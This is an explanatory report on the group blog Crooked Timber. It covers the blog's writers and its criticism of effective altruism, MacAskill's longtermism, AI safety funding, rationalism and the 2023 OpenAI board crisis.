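# Crooked Timber and its criticism of effective altruism, longtermism and AI existential risk

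## What Crooked Timber is, who writes it and who reads it

Crooked Timber is a group blog about politics, philosophy, economics and culture that began in July 2003. Most of its writers are academics, and most are on the left. In recent years several have criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. One of the blog's longest-serving writers has defended the idea of effective altruism there, so the blog has no single view on these subjects.

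### Origins and name

Crooked Timber began as a merger of several blogs. In *Crooked Timber*, a notice on his own website, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2003) announced a joint venture with Chris Bertram of Junius, "the Farrells" of Gallowglass, Brian Weatherson of Thoughts, Arguments and Rants, and others not yet named. An early member recalled twenty years later that the bloggers wanted to post less often and to pool their audiences. The opening post, which Outside the Beltway reprinted that week in *NEW BLOG*, said in mock-antique prose that starting a blog was already "so common as scarce to need an apology".

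Crooked Timber was formed just after the invasion of Iraq, and the war affected who joined. Bertram (2023), in *Happy 20th birthday Crooked Timber!*, recalls that Norman Geras, a strong supporter of the war, took part in the first emails. It became clear that the group could not include both Geras and Daniel Davies, a financial analyst, and it settled for Davies. The writers never agreed on a line, but there were limits to their disagreement from the beginning.

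The name comes from Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay on universal history: "Out of the crooked timber of humanity, no straight thing was ever made." Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, used the phrase as the title of a book of essays against political perfectionism. Memex's *Wednesday 18 March, 2026* (2026) summarises Berlin's argument as the claim that a political programme that tries to remove people's crookedness will end in tyranny.

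### The writers

Six people matter most in this report. Chris Bertram, a political philosopher at the University of Bristol, is a founder of the blog and has written most of its announcements about itself. He also posts a photograph every Sunday. Maria Farrell (2025) acknowledged in an anniversary post that this is sometimes the blog's only post that week.

Henry Farrell, another founder, is a political scientist. Inside Story's *Henry Farrell* lists him as a professor of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University and names his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, where much of his writing on AI appears. His sister Maria Farrell, also a founder, works on technology policy. She once worked for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and has campaigned against state surveillance for nearly thirty years.

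John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, joined within months of the launch and signs his posts "John Q". His book *Zombie Economics* grew out of a series on the blog. Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who has written on the history and philosophy of economics, joined in 2022 or 2023. Lisa Herzog, a political philosopher, is the newest of the six. In a January 2025 notice on Crooked Timber, Quiggin welcomed her and Hannah Forsyth, who writes there about the history of Australian money and banking. He attributed the blog's survival to this steady renewal of the group.

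Not all of them are still active. Eight members posted in the four weeks up to Bertram's *Sunday photoblogging* (2026) of 25 October: Bertram, Quiggin, Schliesser, Herzog, Forsyth, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Miriam Ronzoni, and Speranta Dumitru, who works on migration. Henry Farrell now posts rarely. The archive of posts by Henry Farrell (2026) has an obituary of the novelist John Crowley from 9 August 2026, and the post before it dates from July 2025. Maria Farrell wrote twice in October 2025 against a European proposal to scan private messages, but was not among the eight a year later.

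### How the blog works

Writers sign their posts, are responsible only for their own, and write about whatever they like. Volunteers do all the work, and nobody makes money from it. In February 2026, Doug Muir (2026) wrote about the ancient historian Flavius Josephus in *The Stone Pillars of the Sons of Seth*, Herzog proposed that companies use AI to replace their top executives, and Quiggin thanked a reader who had repaired the site's database after old posts stopped displaying properly.

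The blog's contributors do not follow a common line, as the November 2023 archive of Crooked Timber (2023) shows. In one post, Finn Brunton places effective altruism among the ideologies that thrive around cryptocurrency, and thirteen days later Quiggin defends effective altruism's central premise. Brunton was a guest, writing for a seminar on the political ideologies of Silicon Valley that grew out of an academic workshop held that April. The blog has run seminars since its early years, with a few members and some invited scholars each writing a post about the same book or subject. Past seminars have covered Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty* and Joseph Carens's *The Ethics of Immigration*. Henry Farrell (2023) agreed that the one on David Graeber's *Debt* was among the blog's "most memorable disasters". Several of the sharpest remarks about AI on the site come from guests rather than regular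 members.

Some posts also appear elsewhere. Farrell's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), which uses old theories of language to explain the models behind chatbots, ran both on the blog and in Farrell's newsletter. In autumn 2026 Quiggin reposted a piece from The Guardian, and Herzog reposted a contribution to another site's symposium. A text on Crooked Timber may therefore have had its main audience elsewhere, and members can publish important essays that never appear on the blog.

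The comments have caused the members a good deal of trouble. Quiggin (2011), in *Comments policy*, promised to protect pseudonyms but warned that the blog would, where appropriate, publish the identity of serious abusers. A little over a year later, the historians at U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2013) called its moderation the "gold standard" among academic blogs, though they chose to leave their own comments open. But Bertram (2016), in *Crooked Timber comments*, wrote that a few rude and dismissive people had taken over the threads, and announced that every comment would now wait for a member's approval. He presented this as a trial, but readers were still complaining about it six years later. Bertram (2022), in *The future of Crooked Timber and its comments*, then announced that comments would be off unless the writer of a post turned them on. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher and member,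 pointed out beneath that post that turning them on meant ticking one box. Most writers tick it, and nearly all the posts of autumn 2026 have comments.

Some readers think the moderation protects the writers too much. Under the 2022 announcement, a commenter signing as SusanC, who mentioned being a faculty member, wrote that the blog tolerated less dissent than the university departments she knew. Another, who had commented since 2004, said that holding comments back "ensured the poster definitely won every argument". Others there found the discussion better than anywhere else online. Because the comments are filtered, the absence of an objection from a thread is weak evidence that no reader had it.

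### Readers

The best evidence of the blog's reach is old. Between 2003 and 2005 it appeared in the top 100 of Technorati, a search engine that ranked blogs by the links they received from other blogs. In March 2008 a British newspaper ranked it 33rd among the world's fifty most powerful blogs, though Scott McLemee, then a member, joked on Crooked Timber that the metrics behind the ranking were probably a trade secret. In April 2011 The New York Times picked it as one of seven influential academic blogs. These listings show that other bloggers and journalists paid attention to the blog, but they don't measure its readership. *Happy Birthday to Crooked Timber!* (2023), a post on the rival blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, credits Crooked Timber with partly inspiring that blog, which it describes as much more American in focus and more partisan.

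No recent traffic figures for Crooked Timber are public, and nobody seems to have counted how often academic work cites it. In *The wheel turns, and Crooked Timber turns 20*, Quiggin (2023) thought blogs were unlikely ever to regain the central place they had in the early 2000s.

According to Bertram, the site held 12,513 posts and 574,400 approved comments by July 2023. That comes to about twelve posts a week over twenty years, with an average of 46 comments each. In the four weeks to 25 October 2026, the blog published closer to four posts a week, with an average of about 13 comments each, although the newest posts were still receiving comments. The blog is quieter than it was, but these counts don't show whether it has lost readers in the same proportion.

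Most of the blog's main posts on effective altruism, longtermism and AI drew roughly 17 to 60 comments each. Quiggin's January 2026 post on the history of utilitarianism, which also attacks longtermism, had 73 within a month. These counts look respectable next to the recent average, but they are a poor measure of how many people read the posts. A handful of regulars can fill a thread by arguing with each other, as Bertram complained in 2016. Many readers never comment, and the 2022 announcement drew replies from people who had followed the blog for a decade or two but had previously written a handful of comments or none. The counts also leave out people who read a reposted piece in a newsletter.

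The number of comments also depends on the subject. A member writing on Crooked Timber accepted the argument that comment counts mostly reflect how competent readers feel to comment, and only loosely how interested they are. Recent numbers fit this. In May 2026 a photograph of cherry trees in Bertram's *Sunday photoblogging* (2026) got one comment, while Quiggin's attack on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, four days later, got 101. Almost everyone has an opinion about teenagers and phones, and probably about billionaires and dangerous AI too, so a long thread on AI risk is not a sign that the post was unusually influential.

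### The terms of the argument

Effective altruism is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. The name also covers the movement built on that idea, with its own charities, donors and career advice. Someone can accept the idea and dislike nearly everything about the movement, and much of the quarrel on the blog depends on which one a writer means. Quiggin's 2023 defence was of the idea, which he took to be that if you want to help poor people, you should give them what they most need.

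Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be a great many of them. If the future could hold a thousand people for every one alive today, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, ten times the present population. No ordinary charity could do as much good, which is why the view attracts some people and alarms others. Critics often describe it more harshly. In a January 2026 post, Quiggin wrote that it implies our main goal should be to produce as many descendants as possible, so long as total wellbeing goes up. Some versions of utilitarianism do imply this, but the definition above does not, since a longtermist might care only that future people, however many there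 are, live well.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, though it would be worse than anything in history. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might be one, even if it killed nobody.

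Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Several of the blog's writers use "AI safety" to mean only the field's work on existential risk, which makes their criticism sound broader than it is.

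Rationalism here means an online movement that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members try to reason better, especially by thinking in probabilities and watching for their own biases. Yudkowsky also argued early and insistently that an AI much smarter than people could kill everyone, and the movement took up that claim along with his advice on clear thinking.

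A chain of reasoning links effective altruism, longtermism and worry about AGI. Effective altruists try to work out where effort does the most good. Longtermists argue that most of the good at stake lies in the future, which makes existential risks look like the most important problem, and rationalists supplied much of the case for putting AGI at the top of the list. People often moved between the effective altruist and rationalist movements, and some donors funded both. But the ideas are less closely linked than this social history suggests. Quiggin accepts the aim of doing the most good but rejects longtermism, and a person with no interest in the distant future could still fear AGI because it could kill everyone alive today.

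## The argument over effective altruism and longtermism

### MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*

Crooked Timber's main series on longtermism began in November 2022, two weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Eric Schliesser wrote the series about *What We Owe the Future*, in which William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, argues for longtermism to a general audience. The series ended with its sixth part in March 2023. That post links to a fifth part, but Schliesser's archive on the blog has no post with that number.

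Schliesser (2022) began *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* by saying he would not discuss MacAskill's ties to Bankman-Fried or the charity work unrelated to longtermism, and he called that work "mostly wonderful stuff". He also praised MacAskill's writing and range of historical examples, and allowed that a book meant to build a movement need not meet the standards of a journal article.

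Schliesser's first complaint was about climate change. MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees, which would do enormous harm to the poor tropical countries that did the least to cause it, and he calls this "a colossal injustice". He then argues that even this much warming would probably not lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. According to Schliesser, this is the only place in the book where MacAskill confronts injustice, and he says nothing here about reparations. Schliesser blames longtermism itself, arguing that if there are almost infinitely many future people, their interests will always outweigh the case for repairing a harm to people alive now.

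The passage comes from a chapter about collapse, so MacAskill was not trying to work out what rich countries owe poor ones. He also supports cutting emissions, which would help poor countries. But he has little evidence for his confidence that civilisation would survive, since he admits that most research covers only warming below five degrees. A commenter signing as Joe B., who mentioned working in climate research for almost 40 years, wrote under the second post that there is a lot of uncertainty even at two degrees. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts recoverable fossil fuels at one to three trillion tonnes of carbon, well below the five or ten trillion that some studies assume. That makes extreme warming less likely, but it doesn't show whether civilisation would survive it.

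Schliesser also asked where MacAskill's probabilities come from. MacAskill puts the risks of a breakdown in international cooperation and of a long technological stagnation at around one in three each. Schliesser found that the book's notes often refer readers to a website, with the calculations buried in papers cited there. The website has the full *End Notes* for What We Owe The Future, while the printed book has only a selection, so MacAskill documented more than the hardback shows. But the fuller notes are little help with figures like the two above, which he presents as his own judgement.

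MacAskill lists these risks separately, and Schliesser objects that they are almost certainly connected. Two one-in-three risks will both happen one time in nine if they are independent, and one time in three if either always brings the other. A world war would end cooperation on emissions and might well hold back research too, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between. Schliesser concludes that the book's numbers are too optimistic, which doesn't quite follow. A connection makes two risks more likely to happen together, but it doesn't make MacAskill's estimate for either one too low unless he left out the effect of war. He does write that a great-power war would increase "a host of other risks to civilization", but it is unclear whether his figures include that effect.

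Whether great powers fight or cooperate depends partly on treaties and international bodies, but MacAskill refers to "the international system" and "international coordination" without explaining how they work. Schliesser found this strange in a book meant to launch a movement, because the movement's future depends on how they work.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, found the same gap in MacAskill's history. MacAskill's model for longtermists is the campaign against slavery, and he gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers, above all the eighteenth-century activist Benjamin Lay. Schliesser objected that this account attributes the end of slavery to moral change rather than to war, revolution and payments to slaveowners. MacAskill never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln, and Schliesser could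 not recall any mention of the American Civil War.

MacAskill is more careful than this suggests. He writes that a full history would cover the resistance of enslaved people, and he names Frederick Douglass, Sojourner Truth and Harriet Tubman. But he is asking a narrower question, whether abolition was bound to happen. He reasons that enslaved people had often rebelled, so their resistance can't explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. The surprising part is that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. This is a fair reason to begin with the Quakers but a poor one for passing over Haiti, because its slave revolt succeeded and few others did.

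Brown, the historian MacAskill relies on most, also gives politics a larger role. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview, he traces the British campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. But in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) notes that nobody at the time could have predicted how fast the campaign would spread, which fits MacAskill's view that it might never have happened. MacAskill's omissions matter because he offers Lay as an example to follow, and longtermists who learned only from Lay would expect too much from moral argument.

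Schliesser also thought MacAskill was inconsistent about war. In arguing against world government, MacAskill praises military rivalry for the inventions it produces, but two chapters earlier he worries that a great-power war could cause human extinction. Both claims can be true, but someone who makes both should say which effect is bigger, and by Schliesser's account MacAskill doesn't. MacAskill is unlikely to be careless about war in general, since Scientific American's *'Longtermism' Movement Misses the Importance of War* quotes his complaint that the risks of war have "largely fallen out of the mainstream conversation".

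Schliesser points out a smaller but more damaging problem in the same post. MacAskill claims, without giving a source, that millions of people died because countries responded to Covid-19 in such similar ways. Schliesser followed the only citation in the paragraph before it to a 2020 blog post by the economist John Cochrane, who doesn't make the claim.

### Who may legislate for the future?

Schliesser ended the second post by asking what gives MacAskill and his allies the authority to act as "philosophical legislators" for the future. The question is about MacAskill's idea of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set, and he thinks advanced AI could lock in one set of values for millions of years.

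Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, doubted nearly every step of MacAskill's argument. He objected that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is. MacAskill's example of a malleable age, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, was also the age of the Warring States, so the variety he admires may have depended on the absence of an empire. A paper MacAskill cites on lock-in through AI assumes that most of the world's great powers agree to set up a single institution, which Schliesser took to mean that the danger arises only in something close to world peace. But one power with much better AI might not need anyone's agreement, and MacAskill himself notes that past lock-ins mostly came from conquest.

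The charge of legislating is also somewhat overstated. MacAskill writes that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be "even better" than locking in good values, and Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes his aim as keeping humanity's options open. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes MacAskill's passage and accepts that the intentions are good. But he objects that some people don't want to be open-minded or morally adventurous, and that MacAskill has no theory of how to live with those who will always disagree with him. Schliesser expects such people to feel ignored and then resist.

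This objection is a good prediction about politics but a weaker argument about authority. No policy can have the consent of people who don't exist yet, and MacAskill recommends voting and political activism, which at least involve persuading living people. The objection has more force against rich donors, who can act on their views of the future without persuading anyone.

In *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, Schliesser (2023) discussed how many people there should be. He argued that philosophers who take up this question tend to develop an unhealthy interest in other people's children, and that the subject has long been entangled with eugenics. MacAskill rejects limits on contraception and abortion, but he thinks more people with good lives would be a good thing. John Quiggin replied in the comments that much of the difficulty disappears if governments aim at average wellbeing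 instead of the total. For example, a hypothetical country of twenty million people with a wellbeing score of 5 has a higher total than one of ten million with a score of 8 (100 million against 80 million), but a much lower average. Another commenter, Matt, answered that this works as a rule for governments but avoids MacAskill's question, which is about ethics as a whole. In *Utilitarianism*, Quiggin later blamed the preference for totals on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

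Few of these criticisms would refute longtermism even if all of them were right, because many are about one book. Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, a review in a magazine close to the movement, reports that effective altruists who share MacAskill's worldview also objected to many of the book's details.

### Quiggin's defence

A year after the series began, Quiggin (2023) argued in *In defence of effective altruism* that Bankman-Fried's crimes were no reason to reject the idea behind the movement. He added in the first comment that the movement itself still focused on helping the poor in Australia, but looked to him more like a branch of crypto culture in the United States.

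Quiggin starts from consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their results. A consequentialist asks how much an act of charity helps, and cares much less about how virtuous the giver is. For example, he says that a professional with highly paid skills who is thinking of volunteering in a soup kitchen should spend the time working instead and give the pay to the hungry.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer can earn $100 an hour after tax and the kitchen could hire a cook for $20 an hour. Four hours of volunteering would save the kitchen $80, while four extra hours of legal work would earn $400, which could pay for 20 hours of cooking or go to hungry people as cash. The donation is worth five times as much if the lawyer can get paid for the extra hours, which many salaried people can't, and actually gives the money away.

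The work must also be harmless. A commenter signing as MisterMr pointed out that some people are highly paid because they exploit others. If those four hours of legal work cost poor tenants $320, the advantage over volunteering is gone. Other commenters thought the comparison left things out. One said a particular kitchen might close if its volunteers burned out, and Peter Dorman argued that people who see someone volunteering may be moved to do the same. A consequentialist can count both effects, but they are much harder to quantify than an hourly wage.

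Effective altruists call this way of doing good "earning to give". After FTX collapsed, Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire the movement, told The Guardian that it had done more good than harm, "at least up until" the collapse, though he found the overall balance very hard to work out.

Quiggin bases his case for giving cash on opportunity cost, the idea that whatever a family spends on one thing, it can't spend on another. A desperately poor family might need medicine for a sick child today, or it might do better to buy a sewing machine and earn more next year. Quiggin thinks the family is best placed to choose. He lists exceptions. Mothers often spend the money better than fathers, aid in kind can be harder for officials to steal, and a village without clean water may need a well, which no single household will buy. But he would still ask anyone with a plan to help the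 poor, "wouldn't it be better to just send money?"

Many readers replied that he had defended something nobody disputes. Matt wrote that effective altruists tell people not only to give the poor what they need but to do whatever helps the most people the most per dollar, which would rule out helping poor Australians while poorer people live elsewhere. He added that they often prefer malaria nets and vaccines to cash. Alex SL accused the movement of a motte-and-bailey, in which it answers challenges by defending the modest claim that charities shouldn't waste money, then returns to the bold claim that AI deserves more money than hungry children do. Steven Attewell traced the shift to the phrase "most people", which can come to mean trillions who haven't been born.

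These replies are right that Quiggin's premise is narrower than the movement's. It begins with "if you want to help poor people", so it gives no reason to choose the poor over the far future or a local theatre. But even this modest claim has substance. The commenter GG observed in a later thread that GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, tries to measure how much health a donation buys. That is a much harder test than checking how much a charity spends on its offices, and many well-run charities would fail it.

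### The shallow pond

Singer published the movement's most influential argument in 1972. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, almost everyone agrees that you should wade in and save the child when you can easily do so, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer concludes that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, you ought to do it. He argues that distance makes no moral difference, so buying new clothes when a donation of that money would save a child in another country is like walking past the drowning child.

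In spring 2024, around the time a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried, the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked effective altruism in Wired. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, replied in his newsletter. He read Wenar as arguing that the charities GiveWell recommends do harm as well as good, and that nobody can be sure how the effects will add up. Pettigrew thought neither point justified giving up on the people who suffer most, and he complained that critics rarely offer a workable alternative. Chris Bertram shared the reply on social media and said people had passed Wenar's piece around without "a sober assessment of the merits of his arguments".

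Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, agreed with much of Pettigrew's reply but thought it missed Wenar's argument that aid reliably benefits the people who work in it and distorts local politics at the expense of the poor. The evidence behind GiveWell's recommendations is better at catching some harms than others. For example, a trial that compares deaths in villages with and without malaria nets already allows for people who use the nets for fishing, but it won't show whether a government slowly stops running clinics because foreigners run them.

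Quiggin was harsher about Wenar. In a comment under Schliesser's post, he compared Wenar's argument to that of coal supporters who suddenly worry about the environmental effects of wind turbines. He suspected that Wenar disliked effective altruism for reasons unrelated to consequences and was citing whatever bad consequences he could in the hope that some would persuade people. But Quiggin had formed this view from Pettigrew's account, before reading Wenar, and two other commenters thought that Pettigrew had misread Wenar. Wenar's best-known proposal is that rich countries should stop buying resources from tyrants, and Chris Armstrong argued that Wenar ignores the research on how sanctions hurt the poor.

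Schliesser objected to using the pond as an analogy for world poverty, not to giving to GiveWell's charities. Donors and recipients live on opposite sides of borders, under rules about trade, property and migration that help to make one rich and the other poor. Only collective political action can change those rules. Effective altruists already act together and call themselves a movement, but they have not generally used their collective power to change institutions. Schliesser contrasted them with the followers of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who campaigned in the nineteenth century for education, free trade and representative government.

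Schliesser's example of an alternative is South Korea, which went from great poverty to wealth within a generation. Whatever the causes were, he is confident that foreign charity was not an important one. (American government aid, which was large after the Korean War, is a separate matter.) The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks charity is the only way out of poverty, but it is much less useful to someone with $5,000 to give away, because nobody could have bought South Korea's growth with a donation. Suppose a campaign for fairer trade rules would be worth $1 billion to poor people if it won. Giving the campaign $5,000 would do more for them than handing out the same sum in cash only if the gift raised the chance of winning by more than one in 200,000. That may well be true of some campaigns, but a donor can't learn which ones from South Korea's history, and Schliesser doesn't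 name any.

The philosopher Brian Berkey had replied to this kind of objection in 2018, in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. Effective altruists aim to do the most good, so they should already support political reform if it would do more good than malaria nets. If it would do less, the critic is asking people to help less than they could, and has to justify that. Berkey concludes that the objection is either compatible with effective altruism or implausible.

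Berkey's reply is a better defence of effective altruism as an idea than as a movement. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) argues in the journal Radical Philosophy that an uncritical attitude to existing institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA". If she is right, longtermists will keep undervaluing reform even though their principles permit it. A preference for measurable results could lead effective altruists who work on poverty to undervalue it too, since nobody can run a randomised trial on a change of government. Tim Sommers, an ethics professor who commented on Quiggin's post, said that the movement had responded to such criticism by trying to include institutional change in its estimates, but he doubted that anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

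Schliesser's remaining objections are about history and power. It would be cruel to stop at the pond to find out how the child came to be in the water. But past conquest and oppression may be part of the reason poor countries are poor, and a donor who looks only forward will never consider whether the money is owed. This matters for what governments should do about reparations, but it gives an individual donor little reason to give less or to give to someone else.

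Schliesser thinks philosophers overlook their own power. They reason about ponds and runaway trolleys as though they were bystanders, when their theories influence what governments and rich people do. In 2012, for example, MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn to give, as Crary recounts. Ten years later Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into causes that MacAskill and other longtermists had recommended, including AI safety, and hardly anyone outside the movement had a say in the choice.

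## The 2023 posts on AI safety, rationalism and OpenAI

### The Silicon Valley seminar

In November 2023, a year after FTX went bankrupt, Crooked Timber ran a seminar called "The Political Ideologies of Silicon Valley". It followed a workshop that centres at Johns Hopkins and Stanford had organised that April for historians, sociologists, political scientists and others who had read each other's work but often had not met. Crooked Timber lists ten contributors to the seminar, eight of them guests. One post traced the AI safety work that donors like Bankman-Fried had funded.

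Much of the seminar was about people who are enthusiastic about technology. Henry Farrell wrote about a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who believes that technology is the only lasting source of growth and opposes slowing AI down. Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and called it a creed for the "Religion of Progress" (archived in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley seminar*). The political scientist Dave Karpf titled his contribution "Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law" (*Crooked Timber Series on "The Political Ideologies of Silicon Valley"*). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

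Maria Farrell (2023), in *Silicon Valley's worldview is not just an ideology; it's a personality disorder*, attacked both the people who are optimistic about AI and those who worry about it. She accused technology investors of hyping one product after another, including AI, and cashing out before buyers notice that they don't work as promised. She also wrote that longtermism "grabs attention back from people being harmed". Her best example is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible. Rolling Stone had asked about his silence over Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after criticising racism and sexism in its AI systems. Hinton replied that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. His remark shows how one famous scientist ranks the two problems, but not whether work on one takes money or attention from the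 other.

### Ahmed's study of AI safety

In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, wrote that she and her colleagues began their study in spring 2022 by reading the founding texts on existential risk. They then worked out which research, fellowships, community groups and institutions donors were funding, and described what these produced.

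Ahmed was looking for the field's "epistemic culture", a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina for the habits by which a group of people produce knowledge and pass it on. Particle physicists and molecular biologists, for example, have different ways of deciding that a result is sound. Ahmed found four main features in AI safety:

- Online communities bring people in. A student who has read *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, might join the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, take advice from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and end up with a job at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend.
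- Forecasters predict when an AI model will reach a given score on a test. If a model gets there early, some people in the field take this as a reason to spend more on safety research.
- The research itself covers alignment, unexpected abilities in larger models and rare disasters such as a crash caused by automated trading. It also has a catch-all category that includes privacy and algorithmic bias.
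- Prize competitions offer up to $1 million, split among the winners. Some take place at academic computer science conferences, which helps to bring the field's ideas into the mainstream.

Ahmed acknowledged that a growing number of people in AI safety had no ties to effective altruism or longtermism. But they still had to pass through institutions that people with those ties had built. She worried, in the form of a question, that this could produce an epistemic monoculture, in which one way of thinking about AI crowds out the rest. The phrase adapts an idea from computer science, that companies building on the same few AI models all inherit the same faults. Her own findings on the question are mixed, since the field's research agenda had some room for bias and privacy.

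The full study appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024, with four co-authors. It was part of a special issue whose introduction, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, argues that a small group of rich industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, in which Ahmed and her colleagues observed the community on its forums and forecasting sites and in its competitions. They noticed how much its members rely on trust and reputation. As a remedy, the 2026 paper proposes making researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge them.

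This method is good at showing how a community holds together, but Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out other groups of AI researchers. Without a comparison, they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found only fragile links between the two fields, so both may be insular.

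Ahmed was less careful about the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at the start of that November. She wrote that it looked to "a future hundreds of years from now" and was unconcerned with harms like software that wrongly denies people benefits. She was right about the emphasis, since the declaration that governments signed there is mostly about the most advanced AI. But the declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, which were already worries in 2023, and also mentions bias and privacy.

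People who feared AI didn't generally expect to wait centuries either. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, testified to Canada's parliament that in 2012 he had thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a few decades. Ahmed seems to have confused how long a catastrophe would matter with when it might happen. Many longtermists work on AI because they think it could soon cause a catastrophe that would ruin the distant future they care about.

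Ahmed has since found more signs of the field's influence. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the hundred most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She also says that donors pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and she worries that readers will mistake the field's views for expert consensus.

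### Farrell on OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the day after Ahmed's post, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, Henry Farrell (2023) offered an explanation that starts with an old science fiction cliché. The critic Dave Langford had complained in 1987 about stories in which someone switches on the ultimate computer, asks it the ultimate question, and is told that "now there is a God".

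According to Farrell, the novelist Vernor Vinge revived this cliché. Vinge suggested that people would soon build an AI far better at thinking than they are. It would change the world faster and faster, until nobody could predict what would happen to humanity. He called this the Singularity, after the place inside a black hole where the ordinary predictions of physics fail. Another novelist, Ken MacLeod, called it the "Rapture of the Nerds".

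In the 2010s Yudkowsky and his followers combined the Singularity with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Farrell thinks they were trying to reinvent theology from scratch, by working out what a man-made god might do and how to constrain it. This would have been a curiosity if it hadn't influenced the founders of the leading AI companies, who he thinks borrowed their ideas of AI's risks and rewards "wholesale" from Yudkowsky.

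Farrell gives little evidence for that last step, but there is some. Under Ahmed's post, the commenter Bill Benzon quoted a tweet in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI". OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, and its founders promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. But training bigger models was extremely expensive, so OpenAI added a profit-making arm and took a reported $13 billion from Microsoft, while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, and they reportedly thought Altman was moving too fast. Farrell concluded that the crisis was "a fight between God and Money".

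Farrell qualified the comparison with Scientology. Machine learning works, unlike the devices that Scientologists use to measure people's mental state. Scientology's beliefs help it make money, while anyone who truly fears AI has a reason not to sell it. Most people who work on existential risk are probably not followers of Yudkowsky, and Altman may sincerely believe he is acting for the good of humanity. Farrell also granted that rationalists ask interesting questions. Benzon, who had been posting on LessWrong for over a year despite disliking its ideology, added in the comments that rationalists have no central organisation that can coerce them, and that he had seen them bluntly criticise Yudkowsky's technical knowledge.

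Farrell advised readers to bet on Money, and within days Altman was back as chief executive with Microsoft's support, while Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. But belief may have had less to do with the dismissal than Farrell first thought. By 2025 he was writing that the board had fired Altman for a "reported lack of candor", which a board could object to in any chief executive.

Commercial interests have continued to prevail since then. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a restructuring had left the nonprofit with 26% of the company and Microsoft with 27%, and that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its annual filing. But despite its minority stake, the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known,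 appointed to its board Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who thinks AI systems may soon take over. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees "warning signs" that the nonprofit isn't using its powers independently. People with the fears Farrell described still have a formal say at OpenAI, even if they rarely get their way.

### The alchemists

In June 2025, Farrell reviewed Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. In the review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), he compared believers in AGI with the alchemists who promised eternal life and endless gold to Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor. Karpf also admired the book, calling it "a serious treatment of unserious ideas" in *Book Review*.

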